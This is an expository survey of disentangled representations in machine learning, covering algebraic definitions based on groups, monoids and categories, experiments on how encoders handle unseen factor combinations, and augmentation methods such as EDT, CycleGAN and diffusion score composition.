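The idea that a model should represent separate factors separately predates any agreed definition of it. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) proposed a formal definition based on groups in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. Their main example is a grid world with one object that can move horizontally or vertically and change hue. An object that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the opposite side, and the hues form a circle, so every change can be undone. The group of all changes is a direct product $G = G_x \times G_y \times G_c$, with one component for each kind of change.

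Let $W$ be the set of states of the world and $Z$ the set of a model's internal representations. The map $f : W \to Z$ covers the whole path from a state, through the pixels it produces, to the representation. The representation is disentangled with respect to $G = G_1 \times \dots \times G_n$ if

1. $G$ acts on $Z$,
2. $f$ is equivariant, so that $f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w)$, and
3. $Z$ splits into parts $Z_1 \times \dots \times Z_n$ such that $G_i$ changes only $Z_i$.

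The parts can have any number of dimensions, so position may take up two numbers and colour three. Higgins and colleagues also define a stricter, linear version, in which every change multiplies its part of the representation by a matrix. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) proposes a measure for that version.

The choice of factors matters because some that look separate don't form a direct product. If you turn a die by 90° about one horizontal axis and then about the other, it ends up in a different orientation than if you reverse the order. Rotations about three axes therefore can't each have their own part of the representation, although rotation as a whole can be separate from colour.

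Other groups have too many decompositions. In the grid of coloured digits, suppose we replace the instruction "next colour" with "next colour and two digits up". Together with "next digit", it still generates all 50 changes, and the group is still a direct product, but one component now changes colour and digit together. This decomposition also satisfies the definition, just as the natural one does. Higgins and colleagues leave the choice open and suggest that an agent might discover useful decompositions by acting in the world and observing what stays the same.

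Zhang and colleagues keep the product structure but don't require its components to be groups. They define a transformation $f : X \to Y$ as disentangled if it is equivariant to the actions of a product algebra on $X$ and $Y$. An algebra here is any set with operations that obey stated laws, so groups and monoids both qualify. The definition by Higgins and colleagues is the special case in which every component is a group.

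Both definitions require the output, a colour and a digit, to come in separate parts, but neither requires this of the input. We can't cut an image of a blue 7 into a colour and a shape because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, no object lacks a colour. We can still sort the transformations of the image into those that change its colour and those that change its digit.

### Why size and count need a monoid

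Groups suit colours arranged on a circle but not sizes. Shapes3D has eight object sizes, and if "one size up" has to be an invertible step among them, the largest object must turn into the smallest, which Zhang and colleagues consider unreasonable. Counts and prices raise a similar problem. The natural numbers under addition form a monoid with 0 as the identity, but adding another natural number never undoes "add one".

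One way to handle the upper limit is to leave the largest object unchanged, so that size $s$ becomes $\min(s + 1, 8)$. This is a valid monoid action, but it has no inverse because sizes 7 and 8 both become 8.

Shrinking an image, for example, discards detail that enlarging it can't restore. In *Deep Scale-spaces* (2019), Worrall and Welling built networks equivariant to such changes of scale, using semigroups, which are like monoids but don't need an identity element.

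Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, worked out exactly when the group-based definition applies to an agent that moves through a world. Every action must be possible in every state and must have one inverse that works from every state. A single wall breaks the second requirement. If moving left against the wall does nothing, then moving left and then right leaves the agent one square to the right of where it started.

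The actions in such a world still form a monoid, and Dean and colleagues show that the equivariance equation keeps the same form. They also show that, in a disentangled representation, each component has its own equivariance condition, so one could learn the components separately, even with different algorithms.

If a blocked move is impossible, rather than allowed but without effect, a monoid no longer fits because not every instruction applies in every state. The appropriate structure is a category, in which each transformation can follow only certain others. *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* (2025) develops neural networks for this general case and proves that they can approximate any continuous equivariant map. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* (2026) extends the approach to products of different structures, such as a group with an ordered set. A dataset whose objects vary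 in both hue and size would need such a product.

### Limits of the algebra and later work

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge several gaps between their algebra and practice:

- **Exact equality.** The equation either holds or fails, but a learned recolouring will always be slightly off.
- **No probability.** The model is a fixed function, so the algebra has no place for a smudged digit that is probably a 7 but could be a 1.
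- **One input at a time.** Some useful operations need two images. Style transfer takes the content of one and the style of another. In crowd counting, the counts for two halves of a photograph should add up to the count for the whole.

They also assume that every transformation applies to every image, which is the restriction that the work on categories relaxes.

Yivan Zhang and Masashi Sugiyama continued this work in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023). They compared existing definitions and concluded that modularity and explicitness matter most. Modularity means that each part of the representation depends on only one factor, and explicitness means that the whole representation is enough to recover the factors.

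An encoder can be modular without being explicit, or explicit without being modular. One that maps every image to the same point is modular but not explicit, because its output contains no information about the factors. It even meets the three conditions of Higgins and colleagues, because the group can act on a single point by leaving it unchanged. An encoder that stores the sum and the difference of two factors is explicit but not modular. Zhang and Sugiyama prove that an encoder with both properties allows a decoder that reads each factor from its own part of the code. If the encoder is also modular on the missing pairs, such a decoder would read the 7 in a blue 7 from the same code as the 7 in a red 7.

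The same paper addresses two of the three gaps. It extends the definition to operations with two inputs, though only as a starting point, and to random maps. With random maps, the distribution of each part no longer determines how the parts occur together. For example, if half the images are red and half blue, and half show a 0 and half a 7, all four colour-digit pairs may be equally common, or every 7 may be blue.

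Several existing measures of disentanglement use mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and assume that the frequencies of domain-label pairs stay fixed. Zhang and Sugiyama warn that such definitions may be too coarse when these frequencies differ between training and test data, as they do under combination shift. For example, if every 7 in the training data is blue, a code for "7" also reveals the colour, even if the encoder used only the shape.

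Their analysis also assumes that different combinations of factors always produce different observations. If the domain were orientation instead of colour, an upside-down 6 could look just like an upright 9, and no model could recover both the orientation and the digit from the image.

*Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) addresses the remaining gap, exact equality, by converting logical definitions into numerical measures. A distance replaces "equals", a sum replaces "and", a maximum or an average replaces "for all", and the smallest achievable value replaces "there exists". For modularity, the resulting measure is zero exactly when the definition holds.

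One of their examples has two factors with two values each, which we can relabel as colours and digits. The encoder gives each pair two codes, the first meant for colour and the second for digit:

| | Encoder's codes | Closest modular codes |
|---|---|---|
| red 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 4 |
| red 7 | 3, 4 | 2, 6 |
| blue 0 | 5, 6 | 6, 4 |
| blue 7 | 7, 8 | 6, 6 |

A modular encoder would give both red digits the same colour code. Here their codes are 1 and 3, which have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The colour codes of the blue digits also have a variance of 1. The digit codes have a variance of 4 for the 0s and 4 for the 7s. The average variance is therefore 1 for the colour code and 4 for the digit code, which add up to a score of 5, where 0 would be perfect. This score can serve as a training loss because it changes smoothly with the codes.

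Zhang and Sugiyama tested their measures on ten hand-written functions representing typical successes and failures. One failure, which duplicated factors across codes, got a perfect score on four older disentanglement measures but only 0.06 to 0.67 on five new modularity measures, where 1 is perfect. All the modular functions scored 1 on all five. The test confirms that the measures detect what they should, but it involved no learned representations.

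The modularity measures compare codes across all combinations of the factors, and Zhang and Sugiyama leave partial combinations to future work. In the example above, removing the blue 7 leaves only one colour code for blue and one digit code for 7. Both variances are therefore zero, and the encoder could give blue 7s any codes without affecting its score.

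## Do disentangled representations handle new combinations?

If the training data contains no blue 7s, an encoder can separate colour from digit on every training pair and still give a blue 7 the same code as a blue 0. The algebraic definitions of disentanglement don't rule this out, so researchers have tested how trained encoders handle unseen pairs.

Most of these tests use variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn without factor labels. A VAE's encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers called latents, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. Variants such as β-VAE and FactorVAE add a penalty that pushes the latents towards statistical independence, in the hope that each latent will capture one factor. A common check is the DCI disentanglement score, which is 1 if each latent helps to predict only one factor and lower if latents mix several.

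Researchers usually leave some combinations of factors out of training, then test the model on images of those combinations. They either compare the model's reconstruction with the original image, which tests the encoder and decoder together, or predict the factors from the latents, which tests the encoder alone. The encoder matters more for classification, since a model can recognise the digit in a blue 7 without being able to draw one.

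### Predicting the factors

For *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches. Their image sets included dSprites (flat shapes), Shapes3D (a coloured object in a coloured room) and MPI3D (photographs of objects on a robotic arm).

The "composition" split resembles AXIS, where every training pair is red or a zero. On MPI3D, the two factors are the arm's positions along two axes, with 40 values each. In every training image, at least one of the two positions is among the first six values on its axis, which leaves 1,156 of the 1,600 position pairs for testing.

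For the disentanglement methods, Schott and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a small network to predict the factors from its latents. They trained the supervised networks to predict the factors directly from the images. In the table, a score of 100 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and negative scores are worse than that. Each cell gives the score for the random split first, then the composition split.

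| | dSprites | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 78 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 79 → −6 |
| SlowVAE | 87 → 21 | 100 → 97 | 89 → −17 |
| PCL | 87 → 27 | 100 → 94 | 96 → 11 |
| Supervised convolutional network | 82 → 33 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 35 |
| Supervised rotation-equivariant network (large) | 34 → −9 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 46 |

SlowVAE and PCL learn from pairs of images that differ in only a few factors, which is a weak form of supervision. They did better than β-VAE on dSprites but worse than the ordinary supervised network. None of the 17 approaches reached a score of 50 on the MPI3D composition split. Computer-generated versions of the same scenes gave similar results, so real photographs do not explain the low scores.

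The near-perfect scores on Shapes3D are weak evidence that models can handle missing pairs. The split involves four factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the viewing angle. Each training image has at least one of these factors at its first value, and the other three can take any values. Every pair of values therefore occurs in training, and only some four-way combinations are new. Schott and colleagues also point out that the floor, wall and object stay in roughly the same places, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot.

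On dSprites, too, every pair of values occurs in training, yet β-VAE's score fell to zero. Some dSprites images are ambiguous because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. Removing this ambiguity raised β-VAE's score to 94 on the random split but only to 4 on the composition split. CoordConv, a supervised network that receives each pixel's coordinates, scored 99 on the composition split, so architecture can make a large difference.

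The small readout network scored above 99 on nearly every split when it received the true factors instead of learned latents, so it was not what limited performance. Across the disentanglement models, higher DCI scores correlated with better predictions (0.63), but the strength of the correlation varied between datasets and splits.

### Rebuilding the images

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested how well VAEs reconstruct held-out images, and varied how much they held out. In the easier test on dSprites, they divided each of the five factors into three ranges and removed one of the 243 resulting cells. In the harder test, the only one that removes a pair in the sense of combination shift, they removed all images with a square in the right half, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

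Every model passed the easier test and failed the harder one, regardless of its disentanglement score. Models with entangled latents tended to draw a blob in the right place, while the more disentangled ones drew a familiar shape instead of the square. Montero and colleagues concluded that the models passed the easier test because its images resembled the training images, not because the models could recombine factors.

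### Do the errors come from the encoder or the decoder?

These results left open whether the encoder had misplaced the new combinations or the decoder couldn't draw them. The 2021 study had shown that the decoder can fail by itself. When the researchers removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values, it still failed to draw the missing shapes correctly.

Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, then examined the encoder. They needed highly disentangled models, so they used a task that encourages separation. The model receives two images and an instruction such as "shape", and has to redraw the first image with the shape of the second. It does this by mixing the latents of the two images:

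$$z_{\text{out}} = (1-c) \odot z_{\text{first}} + c \odot z_{\text{second}} .$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and $c$ determines which latents come from the second image. The instruction can set $c$ directly, or the model can learn to compute it.

Many of these models had disentanglement scores above 0.95, but their encoders still placed images of missing combinations in the wrong region, often on top of familiar ones. To rule out the decoder as the cause, the researchers trained encoders without one, using the true factor values as targets. These encoders also shifted new combinations towards familiar ones. The researchers then trained a complete model on all combinations, froze its decoder, and retrained the encoder with some combinations missing, and the encoder failed again.

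The encoder and the decoder can therefore each cause a failure, but the encoder's errors are more serious for combination shift. On Shapes3D, for example, models trained without blue or purple pill shapes usually got the colour right but replaced the pill with a sphere, which is like classifying a blue 7 as a blue 0.

### When factors affect the same pixels

Montero and colleagues suggest that whether a network handles a new combination of two factors depends on whether the factors affect the same part of the image. Floor and wall colours occupy different pixels, so a network can learn each from its own region. A square's shape and position together determine which pixels are white, so the network has to learn how the two combine.

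Each cell in the table gives two image reconstruction errors for Wasserstein autoencoders, which are related to VAEs. The first is for combinations in the training data, and the second is for combinations missing from it. The two errors in a cell can be compared with each other, but errors can't be compared between datasets.

| Missing combination | Same pixels? | Fixed $c$ | Learned $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
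| dSprites: squares on the right | Yes | 2.0 → 45.1 | 2.3 → 44.9 |
| Shapes3D: blue or purple pills | Yes | 7.5 → 224.2 | 5.9 → 214.4 |
| MPI3D: cylinders at some arm positions | Yes | 1.6 → 5.2 | 2.1 → 4.6 |
| Shapes3D: some floor colours with some wall colours | No | 5.9 → 32.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| MPI3D: cylinders or spheres with one background colour | No | 1.7 → 2.5 | 2.0 → 2.3 |

The results mostly fit the explanation, although the error for floors and walls still rose more than fivefold when $c$ was fixed. The location of the missing combinations also matters. A circle's horizontal and vertical positions affect the same pixels, yet a VAE trained without circles in the middle of the image could draw them there, and its loss rose only from 116 to 158. When the missing circles were in the top right corner, the loss rose from 114 to 4,313. The model could interpolate across the middle from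 examples on all sides, but it couldn't do this in the corner.

Coloured digits are among the harder cases because ink colour and digit shape affect the same pixels. ERM still did well on them with 25 training pairs, so this overlap doesn't always cause failure.

### When training data correlate the factors

Correlated training data can also prevent a model from separating the factors. Suppose a generator has separate codes for colour and digit and draws them independently, with the frequencies they have in AXIS. About 18% of its images would show a pair missing from the training data, such as a blue 7, so the generator could fit the data better by making the two codes dependent.

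*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for continuous factors. If the true factors are correlated and the model draws its latents independently, it can match the data distribution perfectly only if its latents are entangled. The usual training objective can therefore work against disentanglement.

"On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data" trained 4,260 models to test how correlations between factors in the training data affect disentanglement. On Shapes3D, it correlated the object's size with the viewing angle and measured how hard it was to separate the two in the latents. With the strongest correlation, the average entanglement score was 0.38 for this pair, against a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. Without the correlation, both were 0.08. The effects on dSprites and MPI3D were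 smaller.

But entanglement didn't always prevent generalisation. Träuble and colleagues found that one Shapes3D model could reconstruct combinations that had almost zero probability in training, even though its latents mixed size and angle. The latents for familiar combinations formed a tilted grid, and those for new combinations extended it in the right directions. Both factors have a natural order, which makes such an extension easier than it would be for digits.

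A simple correction after training, using 100 labelled images, helped separate the factors and reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often gave perfect disentanglement scores, even when the pairs preserved the correlation. This addresses the blurring of factors, but Montero and colleagues' results with supervised encoders show that good separation on training data may not carry over to combinations missing from it.

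*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out that, even with full supervision, codes for two correlated factors can't be both accurate and independent on the training data. It proposes requiring conditional independence instead, which allows the codes to share the information that the correlation creates. This resembles matching features within each label, and it probably has the same weakness when a label occurs in only one domain.

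### Would equivariance do better?

One possible reply to these negative results is that statistical independence, which concerns only how often codes occur together, is a weaker requirement than equivariance. A method that learns transformations using factor labels also has much more information than an unsupervised VAE.

The experiments only partly support this. Labels alone were not enough, since supervised encoders also misplaced combinations missing from training. Equivariance without labels was not enough either. Montero and colleagues found that LieGroupVAE, which learns a group of transformations for its latents, handled new combinations of floor and wall colours but failed when the factors affected the same pixels.

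Schott and colleagues' rotation-equivariant network scored 46 on MPI3D, against 35 for the ordinary convolutional network, but did badly on dSprites. Its built-in equivariance covers image rotations, but the missing combinations in dSprites also involve position, which the network had trouble predicting even on the random split.

The best support comes from the coloured digits, where Zhang and colleagues' method, which uses both labels and learned transformations, succeeded on every split. But recolouring is a simple operation, and MPI3D would be a harder test for the method because moving the arm changes which parts of the object are visible.

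### Newer evidence

The studies above date from 2020 to 2022 and used small images and mostly small networks. Later work has had some success but has not overturned their main result. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) reports that a method for removing bias from generative models reconstructed unseen combinations on Shapes3D better than its baselines. The baselines usually got the object's colour right but often drew the shape paired with that colour in training, much as in the pill experiment.

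*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) also examines decoders. Its networks received the coordinates of a spot as perfectly separated inputs and had to draw it, but failed on unseen combinations of coordinates. Later layers appeared to mix the coordinates again, which could explain why the 2021 decoder failed despite receiving the true factors.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) is more favourable to disentanglement. It argues that a model can perform perfectly on new combinations only if its representation is a sum of separate parts, one for each factor. It also cites a 2024 study in which CLIP models with more disentangled representations were more accurate on unseen pairings of attributes and objects. That study compared existing models, so another difference between them,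 such as their training data, might explain both the disentanglement and the accuracy. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (August 2026) still describes the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalisation as unclear.

### Disentanglement for unseen domains

Some work on disentanglement aims directly at domain generalisation, but mainly at domain shift. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization*, a different group from the one behind the coloured-digit experiments, proposed a method called DDG. It has a semantic encoder $f_s$ for what determines the label, a variation encoder $f_v$ for everything else, and a decoder $D$ that combines their codes. Training minimises the classification loss subject to

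$$d\big(x,\; D(f_s(x), f_v(\tilde x))\big) \le \gamma$$

for any two training images $x$ and $\tilde x$, where $d$ measures the distance between images and $\gamma$ is a tolerance. The algorithm increases the weight on this constraint while the images violate it and reduces the weight once they satisfy it. DDG needs no domain labels.

The constraint fits combination shift poorly. If $x$ is a red 7 and $\tilde x$ a blue 0, combining the semantic code of the first with the variation code of the second should ideally give a blue 7. But the constraint requires the result to stay close to the red 7. A small $\gamma$ therefore discourages recolouring, while a large $\gamma$ lets the decoder change the digit as well.

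The researchers tested DDG on entire held-out domains. With its own generated images added to the training data, it averaged 89.3% on PACS, compared with 87.2% for ERM, and 80.7% on VLCS, compared with 77.8%. It gained 1.3 points on tumour images from different hospitals and 0.3 points on rotated digits. For all methods, the researchers chose settings using labelled validation images from the test domain, which would not be available for an unseen domain.

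## How does augmentation built on label structure work?

If the training data contain no blue 7s, a program that changes ink colours can make some from red 7s, and the new images keep their digit labels. But nobody has such a program for many other changes, such as turning a summer photograph into a winter one. In their method, equivariant disentangled transformation (EDT), Zhang and colleagues therefore learn the transformations from the training data, using each image's domain and label to decide which images to compare.

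### The steps and losses of EDT

We know how a change affects the labels, since "red to blue" turns (red, 7) into (blue, 7), but not how it affects the pixels, so EDT trains image-to-image networks to make the changes. It first selects images that differ in only one factor. For "red to blue", these are red and blue images of the same digit.

Write $\alpha$ for a learned change of colour and $\beta$ for a learned change of digit. Let $\alpha'$ be a second colour change, and $\alpha''$ the single change that should have the same effect as $\alpha$ followed by $\alpha'$. As before, $f_1$ predicts the colour, $f_2$ predicts the digit, and $a \cdot y$ is the known effect of the change on a label $y$. With $d$ as a measure of difference, the four losses are:

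| Loss | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$, matching | $d(\alpha(x),\, x')$ | Transformed images that differ from real images $x'$ in the new colour |
| $\ell_1$, composition | $d(\alpha'(\alpha(x)),\, \alpha''(x))$ | Two changes in a row that differ from the equivalent single change |
| $\ell_2$, commutativity | $d(\beta(\alpha(x)),\, \alpha(\beta(x)))$ | A result that depends on whether the colour or the digit changes first |
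| $\ell_3$, equivariance | $d(f_1(\alpha(x)),\, a \cdot f_1(x))$ and $d(f_2(\alpha(x)),\, f_2(x))$ | A predicted colour that doesn't follow the change, or a predicted digit that changes with the colour |

Changes of digit have matching, composition and equivariance losses of the same form.

For the coloured digits, $\ell_0$ has to compare sets of images, because no red 0 has an exact blue counterpart in the same handwriting. As in a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real blue 0s from recoloured ones, while the recolouring network learns to produce 0s that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones.

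The composition loss covers changes that undo each other, so an image changed from red to blue and back should match the original. For ordered factors such as position, the loss can also compare small steps with large ones, so five learned moves of one unit should match one learned move of five units. This limits the errors that build up when a network applies the same small step repeatedly.

The commutativity loss penalises any disagreement between the two routes from a red 0 to a blue 7. This disagreement can be measured in EDT without real blue 7s.

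The last step is to train the predictor with $\ell_3$, which penalises violations of the four "follow" and "ignore" conditions from the algebra. For the coloured digits, $\ell_3$ is the usual cross-entropy classification loss, so a recoloured red 7 is another training example labelled 7. Zhang and colleagues recommend learning the transformations first, but note that a well-trained predictor can also help improve them.

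The transformations EDT can learn depend on the grid. To learn "red to blue" directly, it needs at least one digit that occurs in both colours. Without one, it can still chain recolourings through other colours, such as red to green and green to blue. A connected grid always allows such a chain, because any path through its cells moves from one colour to the next through a shared digit. If each colour has its own two digits, no two training images differ only in colour, and $\ell_0$ has nothing to compare. EDT therefore also has trouble on the grids where the additive energy assumption fails.

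### From a red 7 to a blue 7

In the AXIS split, 0 is the only digit that occurs in both red and blue. The matching loss therefore trains the recolouring only on zeros, and EDT then applies it to red 7s. If $\ell_0$ were the only loss, training could produce a network that recolours zeros correctly but turns every other red digit into a blue 0.

The other losses rule out that failure. An ordinary blue 0 contains no information about the 7 it came from, so recolouring it red can't restore the 7, and $\ell_1$ is large. A digit predictor that classifies real blue 0s correctly would also label it 0 instead of 7, which raises $\ell_3$. But by the earlier algebra, a set of transformations that consistently swaps blue 4s with blue 7s can satisfy all four losses. Whether the recolouring works on 7s therefore depends partly on what kind of function the network tends to learn.

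Zhang and colleagues used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Because convolutions apply the same operation at every position, the easiest way to recolour zeros is probably to turn red pixels blue wherever they occur, which works equally well on a 7. Changing a 0 into a 7 is harder, since the network has to learn the change from red images and then draw the new strokes in blue.

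A theorem on image translation shows that the zeros alone guarantee little about how other digits are recoloured. Shrestha and Fu (2025), in *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, describe how a translation from handwritten to printed digits can turn a 7 into a 3 even when the translated images have the right distribution overall. The remedy is to fit one shared, invertible translation to several groups of images, such as men and women when turning photographs of faces into cartoons. The data then determine the translation if, for any two separate regions of the input space, at least one group has different probabilities in the two regions. On AXIS, zeros are the only available group for recolouring. Two regions that contain only 7s both have probability zero in that group, so the condition fails for the images EDT has to generalise to.

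Some experimental evidence is more encouraging. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) used 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters. They randomly varied the background brightness, stroke thickness or rotation, and cut the classes to between 5 and 4,828 images each. Classifiers were much less invariant to these changes on the smaller classes, even when later training drew equally from all classes. But a generative network without access to the class labels learned the variations in background and stroke thickness and applied them successfully to characters from the smallest classes.

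Zhou and colleagues left rotation out of the generative test because they knew of no such network that had learned it. Their smallest classes also had five training images, whereas blue 7s have none. Still, the results support the idea behind EDT that a transformation network can transfer a change learned on one label to another better than a classifier can.

### Results on the coloured digits

Zhang and colleagues compared EDT with two ready-made augmentations, Mixup and MixStyle. The table shows mean percentage accuracy on the unseen pairs over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. It repeats ERM's means for comparison.

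| | AXIS | STEP | RAND-0.5 | RAND-0.7 | RAND-0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.7 | 47.1 | 91.1 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| Mixup | 63.6 (12.0) | 36.3 (4.4) | 92.6 (1.8) | 97.6 (1.0) | 98.2 (0.7) |
| MixStyle | 97.1 (1.4) | 95.7 (1.8) | 95.3 (1.8) | 97.6 (1.1) | 98.1 (0.8) |
| EDT | 97.6 (0.2) | 98.1 (0.2) | 96.7 (1.4) | 98.6 (0.1) | 98.2 (0.4) |

EDT and MixStyle nearly solve the two splits with the fewest training pairs. On STEP, EDT scores 51 points above ERM, whereas the best invariance-based method gains less than 3. Once 90% of the pairs are in the training data, the methods hardly differ and ERM has the highest mean.

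Mixup averages two images and averages their labels in the same proportion. If 3s are always yellow and 5s always green, blending a yellow 3 with a green 5 gives an image between yellow and green, with a label between 3 and 5. Colour still predicts the label, so the blended images don't discourage the model from using colour as a shortcut. This may be why Mixup falls 11 points below ERM on STEP.

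MixStyle blends the mean and standard deviation of each channel in a network's feature maps with those of another image, while keeping the label the same. These statistics carry much of an image's colour and little of its shape, and Zhang and colleagues observed that MixStyle changes the colours of the digits. It does this without having to learn how. Its success fits the finding of Wiles and colleagues that hand-designed augmentation helps when it varies the attribute that shifts.

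On AXIS, EDT and MixStyle differ by only half a point, well within MixStyle's variation between runs. The results on coloured digits therefore show that augmentation can solve the task, but they aren't strong evidence that the augmentation needs to be learned.

### When the domain is not a colour

Learned transformations have a clearer advantage on the dSprites images, which show white squares, ellipses and hearts of varying size, orientation and position on a black background. Zhang and colleagues restricted the orientation to a range of 90 degrees to avoid the ambiguity of rotated squares, which left 184,320 images. They trained on ten random paths through these images, with each step changing one factor. The paths contain 830 images, about 0.5% of the total.

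Each factor served as the label in turn, with the other factors as domains. The first column below shows the percentage of shapes misclassified, and the other columns show the mean squared error multiplied by 100.

| | Shape | Size | Orientation | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.8 | 3.76 | 13.13 | 1.97 | 1.87 |
| MixStyle | 59.9 | 6.73 | 13.04 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
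| EDT with $\ell_0$ and $\ell_3$ | 14.4 | 1.30 | 2.09 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| EDT with all four losses | 4.6 | 0.59 | 2.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Random guessing among three shapes would be wrong 67% of the time, so ERM and MixStyle learned very little about shape. MixStyle's blending can't turn a square on the left into a square on the right. It also made the size predictions worse, probably because the average brightness of these images depends on the number of white pixels, and therefore on the object's size. However, MixStyle reduced the position errors about tenfold, and Zhang and colleagues disregard this when they conclude that it brings no significant gain here.

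Adding the composition and commutativity losses cut EDT's shape error by about two thirds and roughly halved the errors for size and position, but barely improved orientation. In sample images, objects become distorted after several moves in a row without the composition loss. Without the commutativity loss, there may be too few suitable image pairs for EDT to learn to change the shape. The error figures compare EDT with both losses to EDT with neither, so they don't show how much each loss contributes.

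The comparison also favours EDT in some ways. All the methods used a small fully connected network as the predictor, which has to learn separately what a square looks like at each position. ERM might have done much better with a convolutional network. EDT also enlarges a training set of only 830 images, and larger training sets usually help even when no combinations are missing.

Zhang and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept. The evidence for EDT comes entirely from synthetic images (counting artificially coloured handwriting as synthetic), in which every factor has an exact label. Even on these images, some transformations were hard to learn, and changes of size and orientation sometimes distorted the shape. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any one network architecture can learn every kind of transformation. They suggest searching for suitable combinations of simple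 image operations instead, since the four losses don't require the transformations to be neural networks.

### Model patching and cycle consistency

An earlier method, *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020), applied learned transformations to real photographs so that classifiers would work equally well on different subgroups of a class. One of its datasets contains photographs of skin lesions, some with a coloured bandage next to the lesion. Bandages are associated with benign lesions in the training data, so an ordinary classifier can mistake a cancerous lesion next to a bandage for a benign one.

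Model patching first learns to translate images between subgroups of the same class, for example between benign lesions with and without bandages. For this it uses CycleGAN, which needs no matched pairs of images. The second stage trains the classifier on the originals and their translations. If an image has one translated version $\tilde{x}_z$ for each of $k$ subgroups and $m$ is the average of the classifier's predictions $f(\tilde{x}_z)$ for them, a consistency loss penalises

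$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z} \text{KL}\big(f(\tilde{x}_z)\,\|\,m\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. A second term keeps the prediction for the original image close to $m$. The classification loss concentrates on the worst subgroup in each class. On the skin lesions, the method improved worst-subgroup accuracy by 11.7% over a baseline that trains for the worst group without translated images.

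Model patching can't fill an empty cell. To translate waterbirds from water to land, it needs photographs of waterbirds on land. It learns each translation within one class, which guards against turning a waterbird into a landbird. One could instead train the translator on landbirds and apply it to waterbirds, much as EDT learns a recolouring from 0s and applies it to 7s, but that would remove the safeguard.

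CycleGAN also has a more general weakness. It trains two networks, $G$ from the first set of images to the second and $F$ in the opposite direction. As *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, explains, a discriminator alone can't fix the translation. A sufficiently large network could send each input to an arbitrary image in the target set and still produce the right distribution. CycleGAN therefore adds cycle consistency, the requirement that

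$$F(G(x)) \approx x \quad\text{and}\quad G(F(y)) \approx y .$$

This still allows unwanted changes if $F$ undoes them. Let $T$ be the correct translation, and let $h$ be a reversible change that leaves the distribution of target images unchanged. Then $G = hT$ and $F = T^{-1}h^{-1}$ produce the right distributions and undo each other exactly. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, prove that each symmetry $h$ of the data gives a different exact solution and that all exact solutions arise this way.

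Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem by using a CycleGAN to turn red floors orange in 3D Shapes (also called Shapes3D). The floors changed correctly, and translating the images back restored the originals almost perfectly, but the walls and objects also changed colour. If all ten wall colours are equally common and independent of the other factors, each of the 3,628,800 ways to rearrange them gives a translation with zero loss, and only one of these leaves the walls unchanged.

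EDT's transformations left the walls and objects unchanged because EDT compares images that differ only in the floor. 3D Shapes has exactly one image for each combination of factors, so EDT could check its output pixel by pixel against the exact target. This gave EDT some advantage in the comparison, so the result shows the value of matched pairs at least as much as the value of the algebraic losses.

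CycleGAN is also limited to two domains. Extensions can handle more, but Zhang and colleagues warn that they may miss changes that leave the overall distribution unchanged. For example, if all five colours are equally common, shifting every image to the next colour produces the same mix of colours as leaving the images alone.

### Can a diffusion model supply the missing pairs?

Generating new images from labels avoids translation altogether. Most recent work does this with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and then create new images from pure noise. In the process they estimate the score, the direction in which a small change to an image raises its log-density fastest. One can request a blue 7 by giving such a model both labels at once. Alternatively, one can combine the scores for the separate labels:

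$$\nabla \log p(x \mid \text{blue}) + \nabla \log p(x \mid 7) - \nabla \log p(x).$$

This gives the score for blue 7s if colour and digit are independent once the image is known. But the generator learns from the same incomplete grid as the classifier. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, show why combining scores then fails. What a model learns for the label 7 alone is

$$p_{\text{train}}(x \mid 7) = \sum_{c} p(x \mid c, 7)\; p_{\text{train}}(c \mid 7),$$

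where $c$ runs over the colours. On AXIS every 7 is red, so "7" comes to mean "red 7" and "blue" comes to mean "blue 0". Adding the two scores pulls the image towards both at once.

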